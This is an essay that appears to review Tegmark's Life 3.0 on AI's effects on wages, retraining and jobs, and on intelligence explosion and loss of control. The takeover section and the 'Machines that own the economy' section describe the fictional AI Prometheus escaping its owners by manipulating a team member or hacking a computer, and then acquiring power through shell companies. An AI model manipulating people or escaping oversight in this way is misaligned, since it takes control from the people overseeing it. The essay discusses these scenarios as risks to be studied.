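Restrepo generalizes this limit on wages in a model where AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power (compute), and compute grows without limit. In the long run, the wage for a skill is then at most A × CEU. A is the value of what one unit of compute can produce. CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding task that people with the skill can do. In the care example, A corresponds to r and CEU to a tenth of an AI-hour.

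In Restrepo's model, comparative advantage does not leave any essential work entirely to humans. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and suggests food and energy production as examples. The supply of human labour is fixed, so a bottleneck that only humans worked on would hold back everything else. AI therefore ends up doing all bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. Other work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, may stay human, but its pay cannot exceed the cost of automating it. Firms leave such work to humans because there are enough workers to keep wages low, so using compute isn't worthwhile.

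Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they could earn at least their old wages there. In an efficient economy, this move could not increase total output, so those workers must already be producing at least as much outside the zone. The proof fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy could also use, although Restrepo expects AI to increase the supply of these. It also applies only to total wages, so some people could still lose a great deal.

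Workers' share of national income still tends to zero, because compute keeps growing while the compute value of human labour does not. Restrepo's rough figures suggest that this could take a while. He puts a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second and all existing computers at about 10^21, so eight billion brains would have between 8,000 and 8 million times as much computing power as the machines.

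If AI progress depends mainly on new algorithms, people whose tasks AI cannot yet do may earn unusually high wages because their skills are scarce. Those wages drop suddenly when AI masters the last of their tasks. High pay for a skill is therefore weak evidence that the skill will last, so the transition could be hard on anyone choosing a career.

Other models leave more room for rising pay. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that physical tasks are harder to automate than cognitive ones, and finds that workers can then keep some share of national income even if compute grows without limit. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), one group of workers does work that only complements automated production, so their wages grow with total output. Both results depend on people keeping some work that AI doesn't take over, and the pessimists deny that this will happen.

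Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model how people and AI form firms. Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are bad at coding and writing but help teams work together. Running one copy of the AI costs 1 unit, and a person who does not work gets the equivalent of 0.25. Without AI, coders and writers earn 4.15 and coordinators earn 2.41. When AI matches the average human, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but wages fall to 2.90 for coders and writers and 1.30 for coordinators. AI copies increase supply and push down prices, while teams that combine different human strengths remain competitive.

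If AI becomes better than everyone at coding and writing, but not at coordination, wages fall further, to 0.39 for coders and writers and 0.48 for coordinators. Once AI is also better at coordination, it reaches the threshold of what Imas and colleagues call superintelligence. At that point, coders and writers still have work because of comparative advantage, but coordinators have none. The model does not cover AI that improves beyond that point.

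In another version, Imas and colleagues raise the value of not working from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy. As the AI gets better at coordination, employment among the coders and writers drops from twelve to zero in a single step. These are model results, not forecasts, but they show why a count of jobs can mislead. People who can accept very low pay may stay employed long after others with the same abilities have stopped working because they need more to live on.

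### When retraining pays

Learning a new skill takes time and money, so it pays off only if the skill stays valuable for long enough. Suppose a four-year degree costs $40,000 a year in fees and lost earnings, then raises pay by $20,000 a year. The student spends $160,000 and needs eight working years to break even. If AI eliminates the pay increase after five years, the student has earned an extra $100,000 and is $60,000 worse off. A one-year course at the same annual cost would break even in four years even if it raised pay by only half as much. Short courses are therefore safer when nobody knows how long a skill will stay valuable.

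The gain also depends on what would have happened without the training. If AI is about to lower wages in a worker's current occupation, moving to another can pay off even if wages in the new occupation never rise.

The best evidence on this so far is encouraging. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied US government-funded job training between 2012 and 2023. Many of the trainees had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. The study matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. Those who trained for other AI-intensive jobs gained less, about $1,040.

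In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for highly exposed workers had risen from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of this came from workers moving into less exposed occupations, which fits Tegmark's advice to avoid work that machines are learning to do.

These findings warrant caution because caseworkers helped decide who received training, and the first version found that the gains came largely from years when employers were short of workers. It also tracked earnings for only three quarters after training, too short a period to tell whether a gain will last five years or eight. Because public money paid for the courses, trainees needed much less time to break even than the student in the illustration.

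*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers in the most AI-exposed quarter of the workforce have an above-average capacity to change jobs. But if millions of people retrained for the same less exposed occupations, they would compete with one another and push down wages there, even before AI could do that work.

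## How the book connects lost jobs to the risks of general AI

Designing AI is a job, so it has a place on Moravec's landscape. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark uses the term "critical sea level" for the point at which machines can design AI. Until then, the water rises only as fast as human researchers can improve the machines. Afterwards, machines can improve machines, perhaps much faster, and the remaining dry land could disappear quickly.

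Tegmark compares this threshold to one that the mathematician Alan Turing found for computers. A computer that can perform a certain minimum set of operations can, given enough time and memory, do anything that any other computer can do. Tegmark suggests that an AI good enough at designing AI could similarly give itself any ability it lacked, including social skills. But this is only an analogy, not a proof like Turing's. Some abilities may depend on data or physical practice that even an AI brilliant at designing AI could get only slowly.

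Tegmark's career advice could stop being useful sooner if AI reaches the "critical sea level", the point at which machines can design AI themselves. If AI improves steadily, a job much harder to automate than bookkeeping may last decades longer. If progress suddenly speeds up, the difference might shrink to a few years. Tegmark's list of relatively safe jobs also includes scientist, engineer and programmer, and automating those jobs would endanger the others.

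The fictional story that opens the book illustrates this order of events. A group called the Omega Team builds Prometheus, an AI with poor social skills and an extraordinary talent for programming AI systems. By the first evening, it can do about half the types of task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small jobs. The Omegas earn more than two dollars there for every dollar they spend on computing, while Prometheus still can't make a decent film.

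Tegmark imagines a first AGI that costs $1 million for each hour of human-level work. It would make headlines but would not start improving itself, because human researchers would be far cheaper. If those researchers eventually cut the cost to $1 an hour, their employer could lay them off and spend the money on computing. The AI would then reduce its own costs further, starting what he calls an intelligence explosion. AI researchers would lose their jobs because machines could do the work for less, the same reason the job pessimists give for everyone else.

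### From human-level AI to a takeover

In chapter 4, Tegmark says that a world takeover by or with AI would require three steps:

1. People build human-level AGI.
2. They use it to create superintelligence, meaning general intelligence far beyond the human level.
3. Someone uses the superintelligence to take over the world, or unleashes it and it takes over by itself.

The first step needs affordable computing power and the right software. Tegmark thinks hardware is no longer a strong objection. Moravec estimated that a conventional computer needs about a billion operations a second to do the work of a human retina, and that the whole brain does about 10,000 times as much as a retina. The total is 10^13 operations a second, roughly the power of a $1,000 computer in 2015. Over five years of continuous use, that computer would cost about two cents an hour, compared with nearly $7,000 an hour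 for the supercomputer in Tegmark's brain simulation example. The software is more uncertain, and Tegmark sees no guarantee that anyone will ever write it.

For the second step, Tegmark borrows two quantities from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. The speed of progress is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Once the AI does most of the research, optimisation power grows along with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence keeps doubling at regular intervals, as in a population explosion. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows by only a fixed amount each year. So an intelligence explosion might never happen if improvements become harder to find. It could also be slow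 if each improvement needs new chips, which take months or years to make, rather than new software, which an AI might write in hours.

The third step requires a superintelligence that can turn its abilities into power. It also requires either owners who want that power or an AI that escapes their control. Prometheus gains power for the Omegas by making money and building a media empire. In other versions of the story, it escapes by manipulating a member of the team or hacking a customer's computer. To escape, it only has to be very competent and have goals that people don't fully share, and it doesn't have to be evil or conscious.

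Competition could keep any one company from dominating. If progress took decades, other companies would have time to copy the technology and push the price of Mechanical Turk tasks down to almost nothing, so the Omegas would never earn the profits that paid for their rise. A single AI might also have trouble controlling all its parts, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return, a very long time for a computer. But competition among AI companies would not protect workers, because the low prices would also push down human wages.

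None of the three steps requires mass unemployment. After its escape, Prometheus hires people to work for its shell companies. Mass unemployment could also happen without the second or third step, because AI that only matched people's abilities could take their jobs if it cost little enough. Both dangers come from AI that can do what people do. Tegmark calls his arguments for the three steps "frustratingly vague" and says his scenarios mainly show how little anyone knows about what will happen.

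### Machines that own the economy

Chapter 3 also connects automation to control in its discussion of law. The legal scholar David Vladeck has proposed that self-driving cars hold their own insurance, so that a car with a good safety record would pay a low premium. Tegmark asks whether machines that may hold insurance should also be able to own money and property. If so, a computer could legally make money on the stock market and pay people to work for it. If AI systems became better investors than humans, machines could end up owning and controlling most of the economy. Tegmark points out that corporations, which are not human either, already own most of it.

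This could happen without any crime or sudden takeover. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that machines own 1% of all wealth and earn 10% a year, while people earn 5%, and that everyone reinvests everything. The machines would own half of all wealth after about 99 years, or after about 34 if they earned 20% a year. Real returns would probably fall as machines ran out of good investments, but if they kept earning more than people, a great deal of property could still pass to them.

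Owning property might protect people as well. In a chapter 5 scenario called "Libertarian Utopia", superintelligent AIs own most of the world and respect property rights, including humans' rights. Some groups of people keep their own zones by forbidding the sale of property there to non-humans. They live better than most people do today, although the AIs are vastly richer. This arrangement depends on the AIs continuing to respect the property of people who could not defend it by force.

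People may lose control even if machines never legally own anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental AI progress could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until people could no longer recover it. These systems have served people partly because they depended on people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines has less reason to care what citizens want.

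Tegmark makes part of this argument in chapter 4, where he notes that human police officers may refuse an order to kill members of some group, whereas an automated force would not. Some jobs therefore protect people who don't hold them. Replacing a police officer with a machine takes away the officer's income and also removes a possible check on the government. Tegmark's discussion of employment in chapter 3 leaves this out because it is mainly about what jobs provide to workers.

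*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a route that involves more material hardship, in which displaced workers can no longer afford basic necessities and society gradually loses control. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs. A basic income could block this route, but it would do less about the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people who live on government payments still depend on whoever decides whether to continue them.

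Both routes assume that AI will keep advancing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption is questionable because the voting and revolt that Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention could slow AI down. But this protection is strongest early on, while governments and firms still depend on people.

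### Income and purpose without jobs

Tegmark does not think the end of paid work has to be bad. He argues that people want jobs for income and purpose, and that a society with productive enough machines could provide both in other ways. The simplest way he describes to provide income is a basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Supporters say it avoids the cost of deciding who qualifies for welfare. Critics worry that welfare for the poor discourages work, but Tegmark points out that this would not matter if nobody worked anyway.

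Governments could also provide free or subsidised healthcare, education, transport, childcare and housing for the elderly. These services would lower the cost of living and could create jobs. Even if machines were better at every job and companies had stopped hiring people, a government could choose to pay people to look after children and old people. These carers could earn a living even though robots would be cheaper.

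Technology has made some things free without government help, including encyclopedias, maps and phone calls. Tegmark thinks that if machines could one day produce all current goods and services at minimal cost, fairly modest taxes would be enough to make everyone better off. But he stresses that sharing the wealth is possible, not certain. Americans disagreed about whether it should happen at all, and some groups had been getting poorer for decades.

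His hope also depends on who controls the machines. A government could tax human owners only if it still had power over them, and taxing superintelligent owners might be even harder. Tegmark cites evidence that democracy works better with a large, well-educated middle class, because it is then harder to manipulate voters and harder for rich people to buy influence. It may therefore be easier to agree on sharing wealth before most people lose their economic importance.

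In discussing purpose, Tegmark cites a 2012 review of many studies, which found that unemployment tends to harm well-being in the long term, while retirement has both good and bad effects. This suggests that lacking a job is only part of the problem, since retired people also lack jobs but usually have a pension, and few people think less of them for not working. Psychologists have found that jobs can offer friends, self-respect, a feeling of being needed and enjoyment in doing something well. Tegmark argues that families, clubs, sports, religious groups and learning can offer these too, if society makes a serious effort to support them. The experience of retired people is only partial evidence for this, since most of them had decades of work in which to build friendships and a sense of achievement.

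### Tegmark's later campaigns

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called for a six-month pause, placed a question about automating all jobs just before questions about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation. The technology news site Ars Technica called these questions "loaded" in *Fearing loss of control AI critics call for 6 month pause* (2023), because some of them presumed scenarios that many AI researchers disputed.

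Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and drew attention away from harm AI companies were already doing, including to workers. That January, *Time* magazine had reported that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour.

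The proposed pause would have done little for them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute was not asking anyone to withdraw systems already on the market. The critics were therefore right that the letter did not address present harm to workers. It is less clear that concern about future AI makes governments do less about present harm, since they could regulate both working conditions and the training of powerful models.

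The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The ban had no end date, unlike the delay of months requested in the 2023 letter. The statement's preamble listed "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" among the concerns, along with loss of freedom and possible extinction. The institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and of political figures as different as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

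Tegmark's comments in 2026 focused more on control than on work. According to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026), he told the science communicator Brian Keating in October that superintelligent AI would be like a new species because it could copy itself. He said robots smarter and physically more capable than people could clear land, build factories and make more robots. He asked whether the systems running the planet would still need people.

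He also returned to horses, with a less comforting comparison than in *Life 3.0*. He contrasted horses, which people keep because they are useful or likeable, with ants, which people destroy when they get in the way. In his example, robots plan to cover California with data centres and residents try to stop them. Horses do well because their owners choose to look after them, and people without economic value or political power would depend on a similar choice.

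In November, Tegmark appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in the episode *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*. By then the institute had adopted the slogan "Fighting for a human future", and its recent projects included a Pro-Human AI Declaration and a campaign called Protect What's Human.

### How close machines are to designing AI

When Tegmark wrote the book, most leading experts expected AGI to take decades to centuries, and some expected it never to arrive. About half of the AI experts at a conference he helped organise in Puerto Rico guessed it would come by 2055. At a follow-up conference two years later, about half guessed it would come by 2047. A teenager who believed the 2047 guess in 2017 could expect about thirty years before AGI, which is most of a career.

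By late 2026, AI was already contributing a good deal to its own improvement. The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

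These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, METR's separate tests of publicly available models point in the same direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

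Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and argues that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

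The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by moving its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. This is a demanding version of Tegmark's critical sea level. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would meet or exceed the book's definition of AGI.

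Lifland and colleagues acknowledge most of the forecast's weaknesses. They published it quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November, and they are not sure why it was wrong. Their simple extrapolations have the superhuman researcher arriving between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while a version of their main model gives February 2027. The METR assessment was also their biggest single source, so their forecast and Cotra's argument do not independently confirm it.

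In his July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects future jobs to be radically different and people to have to adapt a lot.

Narayanan could be right about jobs even if Lifland and colleagues are right about AI research, because employers may take years to use what machines can do. An AI company could replace all its researchers in 2027 while hospitals still needed nurses, because even with a good design for a nursing robot, it would still take time to build the factories to make millions of them. The main uncertainty is whether AI would also shorten these delays. Existing firms may be slow to reorganise, but they would have less time to do so if new firms run almost entirely by AI could undercut them,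 as Prometheus's companies do in the book.
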